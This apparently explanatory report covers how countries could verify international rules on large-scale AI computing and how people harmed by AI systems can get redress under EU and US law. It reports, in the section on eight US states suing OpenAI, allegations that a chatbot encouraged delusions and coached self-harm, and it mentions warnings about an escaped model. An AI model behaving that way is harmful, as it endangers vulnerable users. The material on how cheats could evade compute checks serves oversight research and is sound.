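If all four are true, all large-scale computing complies. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so a strong check in one place can't make up for a weak one in another. If an inspector has a 90% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a sensible cheat will build a hidden one and face a 20% risk of being caught. A cheat can also do half the work in each place, so the inspector has to investigate gaps smaller than a full violation.

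The plan doesn't settle whether the rules themselves are any good, and it can't make up for a weak safety test.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so one layer could catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it contributes | What the inspector must trust | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip used | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Chips that can withstand attack by a state |
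| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The taps and the computers that analyse the samples | Taps for the fastest links, and software to interpret the data |
| Analogue sensors | Readings such as power use, which indicate how much work chips did | The sensors, their seals and a secure set of computers for repeating work | Accurate ways to turn readings into operations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff on any kind of violation | That enough people know, and that one will speak | Mostly agreement to run them |
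| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | That people can't keep up a shared lie | A reliable way to spot a good liar |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's cooperation | The agency's sources | A way for other countries to check the evidence |

In theory, a chip can provide the most precise evidence of what was computed, because it processes the code and data itself. But this is harder to secure than the attestation of a deployed model, because the cheater may be a government with influence over the chip's manufacturer. Existing security features have a poor record even against weaker attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. Manufacturers often can't fix a flaw in hardware they have already sold, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would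 cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because they are separate devices. They can be simple enough for both sides to examine, and engineers can add some versions to existing data centres. But they measure chips from the outside, so their readings have a margin of error that can leave small violations undetected. Narrowing that margin might take a device for every chip, or millions of devices. The best taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that links the chips.

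Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and a large project involves many people who could report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. A government hiding a violation would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chance could be much lower, and the group will shrink as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. If everyone has these meetings, attending one doesn't identify anyone as an informer.

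Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without permission, but a country without a strong agency would have to trust what another country tells it.

Three layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance if they failed independently. They probably wouldn't fail independently, because a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. But a government that tampers with chips or sensors needs engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

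### Accounting for compute

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to train or run a model. Inspectors can check it somewhat as auditors check money, by comparing what a data centre could have computed with what its operator says it computed.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of their capacity for 90 days, they perform

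10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The operator declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 1.1 × 10^25 operations unaccounted for. This is slightly more than the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

There may be an innocent explanation, because the declared run would account for everything if the chips ran at 26% of capacity. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. An inspector who always assumed 40% would therefore accuse some honest operators and fail to catch some who cheated.

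They describe three ways to do better. The simplest is to compare how long the declared work should have taken with how long the chips were available. The chips were available for 21.6 million chip-hours, and at 40% utilisation the declared run needed about 13.9 million, so the operator has to explain the other 7.7 million. If the operator blames inefficient software, the inspector can offer engineers to help improve it. But an operator whose software is secretly more efficient than the inspector thinks can finish the declared run early and use the spare hours for something else.

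Electricity meters give a second estimate. Suppose the chips drew an average of 700 watts each and used 5.4 × 10^13 joules in total, and tests show that this kind of work yields about 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. Multiplying the two gives 3.1 × 10^25 operations again, so slow software no longer explains the gap. Chips sometimes recalculate a result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory, but this would explain the whole gap only if the operator's chips had done 55% more arithmetic than the declared run needed. The estimate also depends on the conversion from joules to operations, which varies with the type of work and the temperature. A 10% error in the conversion shifts the total by 3 × 10^24 operations.

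The third way is to compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared work produces on similar chips. A cheat might be able to compress the work into fewer hours while imitating that pattern, and researchers still need to find out how feasible this is.

All three depend on the declared run being genuine, since otherwise an operator could fill any gap with invented work. The inspector can test this by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the run on secure computers. If 0.1% of the operator's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The repeated results need only match the originals closely, as with a chatbot's answers.

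An unexplained gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand that the data centre pause.

### Finding the chips

Compute accounting works only in data centres that the inspector knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

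Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the signal and the answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most

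200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and one of them answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Even if the signals travelled by radio, which carries them about 50% faster than glass fibre does, the chip could be at most 1,500 km from the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there.

Winding cables and busy networks can delay a chip's reply to a server, making the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close to the server, while a slow one doesn't show that anyone has moved it. Replies to several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

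Checking a chip's location fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself. A cheap device in Malaysia, for example, could then answer for a chip that is running elsewhere. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is doing.

Neither method can find a chip that the inspector doesn't know exists, so records need to begin at the factory. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If 10,000 of a million registered chips had gone missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Millions of chips are already in use, and their owners would have to account for them retroactively.

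### How soon this could work

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They favour hardware placed outside the AI chips, which might take only months of focused work to design and install, although they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using it at scale are uncertain. The main part of their plan is a neutral data centre that both sides would help to build and guard. One side would bring its secret models and data, the other would bring its secret tests, and only the results would leave. Hashes made during the original work would show that the operator had brought the right files.

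Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic about the technology and judged that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research. They were more hopeful about access, because an inspector who can walk into a data centre needs less sophisticated equipment. One of their more promising ideas, which wouldn't require the inspector to see any code, is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the group to join others in a large training run.

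*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter inside the chip that counts operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started around the beginning of 2027, the meter would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Existing software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

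These timetables conflict less than they seem to, because the estimates in months are for separate devices and the estimates in years are for new features inside chips. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore do best to begin with inspectors and separate devices. Ansari also argues that the equipment only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it. That standard is much easier to meet, and a country would still have to explain a broken seal in its data centre.

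*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of all the content that passes through. The inspector receives only the hashes, and can later ask the operator to take the matching data to a secure site for checking. The device also rewrites addressing details and evens out the timing of messages, since an operator could use either to smuggle information out. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. The researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

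The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it wouldn't prevent the training itself or help find hidden data centres. Guards would still have to look for extra cables and for people carrying storage drives.

Money may be a bigger constraint than engineering. Baker and colleagues could identify only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million the following year for a broader group. The five-year estimate depends on a serious effort, and this funding falls well short of that.

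### What nuclear inspection can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined each of 24 IAEA tools. Many rely on measuring nuclear material and have no obvious equivalent for software, but some can be applied to AI.

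Krawec rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec rated the feasibility of voluntary reporting by developers as medium, because it depends on their goodwill, and that of a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low, because no international body has the power to demand it. Scher and Thiergart's view that inspectors could start counting chips immediately is compatible with this low rating, because counting is easy but governments must first agree to let inspectors in.

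The IAEA also checks a country's declarations against inspectors' findings and public information. An AI inspectorate could similarly check declared chips against factory sales and satellite images. Its job would be harder in one respect, because a chip that trains a dangerous model looks exactly like one that forecasts the weather. An inventory can therefore show how much computing a country is capable of, but not what the chips were used for.

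The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and it mainly refers suspected violations to the UN Security Council instead of punishing countries itself. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on powerful governments to help detect violations and to enforce the rules.

### Objections

Many people will worry that monitoring computers could lead to monitoring people. Baker and colleagues reply that inspections would cover only very large projects, leaving out home computers and small businesses. That protects people who run their own models, but not the users of large services. The device designed by Cankaya and colleagues requires the operator to keep everything it hashes, including users' conversations, for as long as the agreement specifies. The distressed man's late-night chats could then be stored for years because of an unrelated treaty. Negotiators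 could reduce this harm by having inspectors draw their samples quickly and letting operators delete the rest.

Some proposals would also concentrate power. Engineers could build chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence, and whoever issued the licences could then shut down another country's AI industry and cut off customers such as the letting-agent firm. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues describe a safer alternative, in which each country issues its own licences and the inspector can see them but not block them. This weakens enforcement, but the trade-off seems reasonable because few governments would let a foreign body shut down their chips.

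Companies and armed forces will fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. A model's weights are worth a great deal and fit on a few storage drives. In a secure data centre, the inspector could provide the computers while the host searched everyone who left and limited the information that got out, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail". Similar arrangements have worked for decades in arms control, where hosts accompany inspectors throughout their visits. These measures reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, because guards can take bribes and devices can have hidden flaws.

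The hardest objection to answer is that developers will learn to train dangerous models with less compute. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 300 in five years, even if chips get no faster. Inspectors looking for thousands of chips would miss it. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back any given ability forever. Its purpose would be to make sure governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. For the hospital patient, this might mean her hospital has an extra year or two to repair its systems. It wouldn't protect her from criminals who already have a capable model and need only a few chips to run it.

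### Where politics stands

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not create an agreement to use the tools.

The United States and China have since begun to talk. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks left out US controls on chip exports. That may have made them easier, but it also set aside an obvious bargain, in which the United States would sell China more advanced chips if China accepted checks on how it used them. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two countries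 had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents by 28 September. A channel could carry an urgent warning about an escaped model, but each government would decide what to report, and the other would have no way to check it.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The promise is also one of the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort, mainly because armed forces are very reluctant to let outsiders examine their weapons.

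Researchers are studying what the US and Chinese governments could check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, draws on past cooperation and argues that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks the two countries work on together.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, for its presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

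The aim of independent checks comes closest to inspection, but the announcement doesn't say who would choose the experts or what they could see. If they worked with a company's permission, as METR does at Anthropic, they could tell the public a good deal about that company. A rival government would also want to know whether it could send its own experts and whether they would be allowed to count the chips.

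## From a finding to protection for the person affected

An auditor or a journalist can prove that an AI system is harming people, but the harm will continue until someone acts on the proof. The table shows what can follow a finding that a hiring tool wrongly rejects some applicants. The tool is the one that scored the woman applying to the accounts department. In this example, she lives in the EU.

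| Step | Who can take or order it | Where it usually stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | A regulator or court, by demanding the data | The company disputes the method and nobody else can repeat the test |
| Limit use | The employer or vendor at once, a regulator after a procedure | The employer has no other way to handle the applications |
| Correct the system | The vendor, or a regulator that sets a deadline | The vendor fixes the symptom and misses the cause |
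| Identify the people harmed | The employer or vendor, or a court in a lawsuit | The records are missing |
| Tell them | The employer, usually by choice | Its lawyers expect claims |
| Reopen decisions | The employer, or a court for people who sue | The job has gone to someone else |
| Compensate | A court, or the employer in a settlement | The applicant can't prove what she lost |

The law is strongest on the first three steps. Under the AI Act, authorities can order a correction, a withdrawal (which stops further supply) or a recall (which takes the system back from customers or disables it). The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office these powers over systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as most big chatbots. The office can also charge the company for enforcement costs. National authorities will supervise most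 hiring tools.

After that the law is much weaker. The AI Act doesn't require a company to search for the people its system has already harmed. EU data-protection law requires companies to warn people about a serious leak of their data, but they have no general duty to tell people that software assessed them incorrectly. A vendor can therefore fix its tool and satisfy the regulator without anyone reconsidering the people who were wrongly rejected.

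### What each week of delay costs

Suppose the tool judges 20,000 applications a week for all the vendor's customers, and an update makes it wrongly reject an extra 1%, or 200 people a week. If the vendor takes *D* weeks to find the fault and *R* weeks to fix it, the number of people harmed is

200 × (*D* + *R*) = 200 × (6 + 4) = 2,000

| Change | Weeks of harm | People harmed | People spared |
|---|---|---|---|
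| None | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2,000 | |
| Halve the repair time | 6 + 2 = 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Halve the detection time | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Stop using the tool once the vendor finds the fault | 6 | 1,200 | 800 |

Halving the detection time spares more people here than halving the repair time, but only because detection takes longer. If the vendor found the fault in two weeks and needed eight to fix it, halving the repair time would spare more people.

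Stopping the tool is better than both, but employers then need another way to handle applications. Reading 20,000 applications a week at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, the full-time work of 25 recruiters. If the vendor kept the version from before the update, going back to it would take far less work.

To help the people already rejected, the vendor needs decision logs that record each application, its score and the tool's version. It can then run the corrected tool on all 200,000 applications from the ten weeks and find those whose result changes. If the vendor kept no records, nobody can find the 2,000 mistakes. If it kept only names and outcomes, someone would have to search every rejection for them, which means about 160,000 rejections if the tool rejects four applicants in five.

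Routine deletion can destroy this evidence while the company is still working on the fix. Suppose the vendor deletes applications after four weeks. If it stops deleting on the day it finds the fault, it has already lost the first two weeks of records, which cover 400 of the victims. If it waits until the repair is finished, it will have lost six weeks of records, covering 1,200 victims. A regulator's first order should therefore be to stop the deletion.

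By then many of the jobs will be gone. If each wrongly rejected applicant had a 10% chance of getting the job, about 200 of the 2,000 lost one, but nobody can say which 200. Courts in some countries award compensation for the lost chance. If the job was worth €30,000 to each applicant, each would receive €3,000. An employer could also offer everyone affected an interview for the next vacancy, which costs little and may be what most of them want.

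### Complaint and explanation in the EU

Article 85 of the AI Act gives the public the right to complain to the AI Office and national authorities. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that public-interest groups, as well as the people affected, can complain. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* promises complainants little beyond a reference number, and a notice if the complaint falls outside the AI Office's remit.

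If a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a system, the office must reply within four months and state whether it will act. So the distressed man's family might do better to persuade their national authority to make a request than to rely only on their own complaint.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in a listed use and the decision seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right formally begins on 2 August 2026 but, like the duty to report serious incidents, it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect for listed uses in December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out this delay.

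The job applicant has a more useful right today under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually contest them and have a human review them. The software alone rejected this applicant, because the employer's recruiters never see anyone below the top fifth.

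An employer might try to avoid the rule by having a recruiter glance at each rejection. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court interpreted in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer could demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for example that two more years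 of bookkeeping would have put an applicant in the top fifth. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

An explanation like this can expose a mistake about one person, such as the tool misreading the dates on her CV, but it can't show whether the tool treats women worse than men. The company also chooses which change in the data to describe, and it may well choose the least embarrassing one. The right can be slow to use, too. The Austrian customer won a ruling that the company owed a better explanation, then had to go back to court because the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce it.

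### Compensation for a defective product

A person harmed by an AI system may need compensation as well as an explanation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products, including chatbots already on the market. Lawyers will probably argue about whether a large update turns an older chatbot into a new product.

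The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so the distressed man could claim if he had a diagnosis. The terms of service can't take that right away. The hospital patient could in principle claim for an injury caused by the cancelled operation, and the involvement of criminals would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But she would have to find out which model the criminals used, then show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

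The job applicant gets nothing under the directive, because it does not cover losing the chance of a job. She would have to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive does not cover these financial losses either.

For those it does cover, the directive eases the problem of proof. Suppose the man's family sues the provider of a new chatbot:

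1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and a doctor's report.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results and alerts from its monitoring. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the provider doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
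4. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that one caused the other. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The provider can try to rebut each presumption, but a regulator's finding that a chatbot broke a safety rule could still spare a family from having to prove the hardest part of its case. For personal injuries, this is the strongest link in EU law between checking a system and compensating the people it harms.

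In most countries the provider can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't argue that the defect appeared after release if its own update caused the defect or if it failed to supply a necessary safety update. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

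The directive would not compensate Hugging Face for the incident, because Hugging Face is a company and the directive compensates only people. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, and it doesn't make manufacturers liable for products they never put on the market, such as OpenAI's prototype.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them last year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament argued in October about whether to revive them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the July amendment, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. This is a weak answer to victims, because the Act provides for orders and fines but no compensation.

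### Eight states sue OpenAI

Americans have no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. They rely more on lawsuits after harm has occurred. State attorneys general bring some of the most powerful of these suits, and they don't need a victim to start the case.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The suits rest on consumer-protection law, according to *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (Associated Press, 2026). *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Florida's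 complaint, filed in June, instead treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said state law lets her act for all the Iowans harmed (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). That could help a man too distressed to bring his own case. A man in a state that hasn't sued would have to find a lawyer, as dozens of families and individuals already have.

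*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also calls for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". It has a point about industry-wide policies, since a court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors. But new protections don't settle whether the older product harmed people or whether OpenAI misdescribed it. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

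The states' earlier litigation against Meta suggests what they could win from OpenAI and how long it might take. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and in August 2026 the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will end in 2029, after several newer versions have replaced the chatbot the distressed man used.

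### When the victim is a firm

The five-person firm that sells an assistant to letting agents can be both a victim of a faulty model and a defendant. Suppose its assistant tells a tenant that a smell of gas is harmless, and an explosion injures him. Because the firm sold the product under its own name, the new directive makes it liable for the whole injury, even if the fault lay in another company's model. The tenant could also sue the model's developer. If the firm pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer, though their contract may make that difficult.

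The firm can complain to the AI Office about its supplier only for breaches of the Act's duties on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A price rise or a sudden withdrawal is not in itself a breach. The firm also can't complain anonymously. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the supplier can read the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it.

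A good contract would protect the firm more directly by requiring the developer to give notice before changing the model, keep a fixed version available for some months, compensate the firm for outages and share the cost of claims. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a firm of five people mostly has to accept what the developer offers everyone. Its best protection may be a second model that it has already tested. If losing its supplier for three weeks would cost €30,000, and it expects this once every five years, having a replacement ready is worth up to €6,000 a year.

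Insurance could cover some of what remains, but insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues, in their paper on frontier AI auditing, want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require frontier companies that win public contracts to carry explicit AI cover. Until then, the firm should get its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers the assistant's advice. It will also need its logs, since an insurer can refuse a claim that the firm can't document.

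### How often people use their rights

Most rights specific to AI are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence comes from older rights. American health insurance is a useful comparison because patients at least know that the insurer refused them. The research group KFF found that in 2023, people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals.

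This suggests that many people with a winnable case never appeal. It doesn't mean that 80% of all the refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If the 2,000 wrongly rejected applicants behaved like these patients, 240 would complain and about 190 would win, leaving more than 1,800 with nothing. The true result would probably be worse, because a rejection email that doesn't mention software gives them no reason to complain.

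Data-protection complaints have a discouraging record too. The privacy group noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before EU data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. (It brings many such complaints itself, and a company may correct a fault without a fine, so the share of people who got something useful is likely higher.)

People who challenge an automated decision do better when an organisation backs them. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for several Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after automated fraud checks, and ordered the company to explain its decisions. A drivers' union had supported the case. Uber did not fully comply for two of the drivers, and a court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

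### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay all their childcare benefits over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to choose which claims to examine, and one of the program's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who reviewed these claims did not learn why the program had chosen them.

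The parents used their rights to file objections with the authority and appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small shortfall. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

In March 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the families, but the authority did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families. The government began to put things right on a large scale only after two more years of pressure from journalists and members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It had promised victims at least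 €30,000 each, but by then many had lost their homes or jobs.

Better software would not have prevented all of this, because the harshest demands came from how officials and judges applied the law. But the complaints and the lawyer were right. The authority kept treating each family as a separate dispute, so when one parent won, it did not check the cases of parents who had received the same letter and given up.

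### The case against relying on individuals

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to make good use of an explanation. Automated decisions often do the most harm to people who have the least of all three. A harm can also be large in total but too small for any one victim to sue over. If a fault costs 2,000 people €200 each, they lose €400,000 in total, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over €200. The company can settle with the few who do and leave the fault in place.

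These are good reasons not to make individuals the main enforcers of a rule, but weaker reasons to do without individual rights, because regulators can be slow, short of staff or too close to the companies they supervise. One Austrian customer's dispute over a €10 phone contract led to a legal interpretation that applies across the EU. The new product liability directive also allows representatives to bring many victims' claims together, so 2,000 losses of €200 can become one case worth bringing.

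Counting complaints can also protect people who never complain. Suppose only 1% of the 200 people the hiring tool wrongly rejects each week complain, and every employer passes the complaints on to the vendor. The vendor would get two valid complaints a week, or five in about two and a half weeks. If the rules required a check of the whole system after five valid complaints about the same version, the check could expose the fault well before the six weeks in the example, even with some time to review each complaint.

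The company or agency should then correct every affected decision without waiting for claims. After the audit of DUO's student-grants algorithm, the Dutch government set aside €61 million in 2024 to repay more than 10,000 current and former students, whether or not they had complained.
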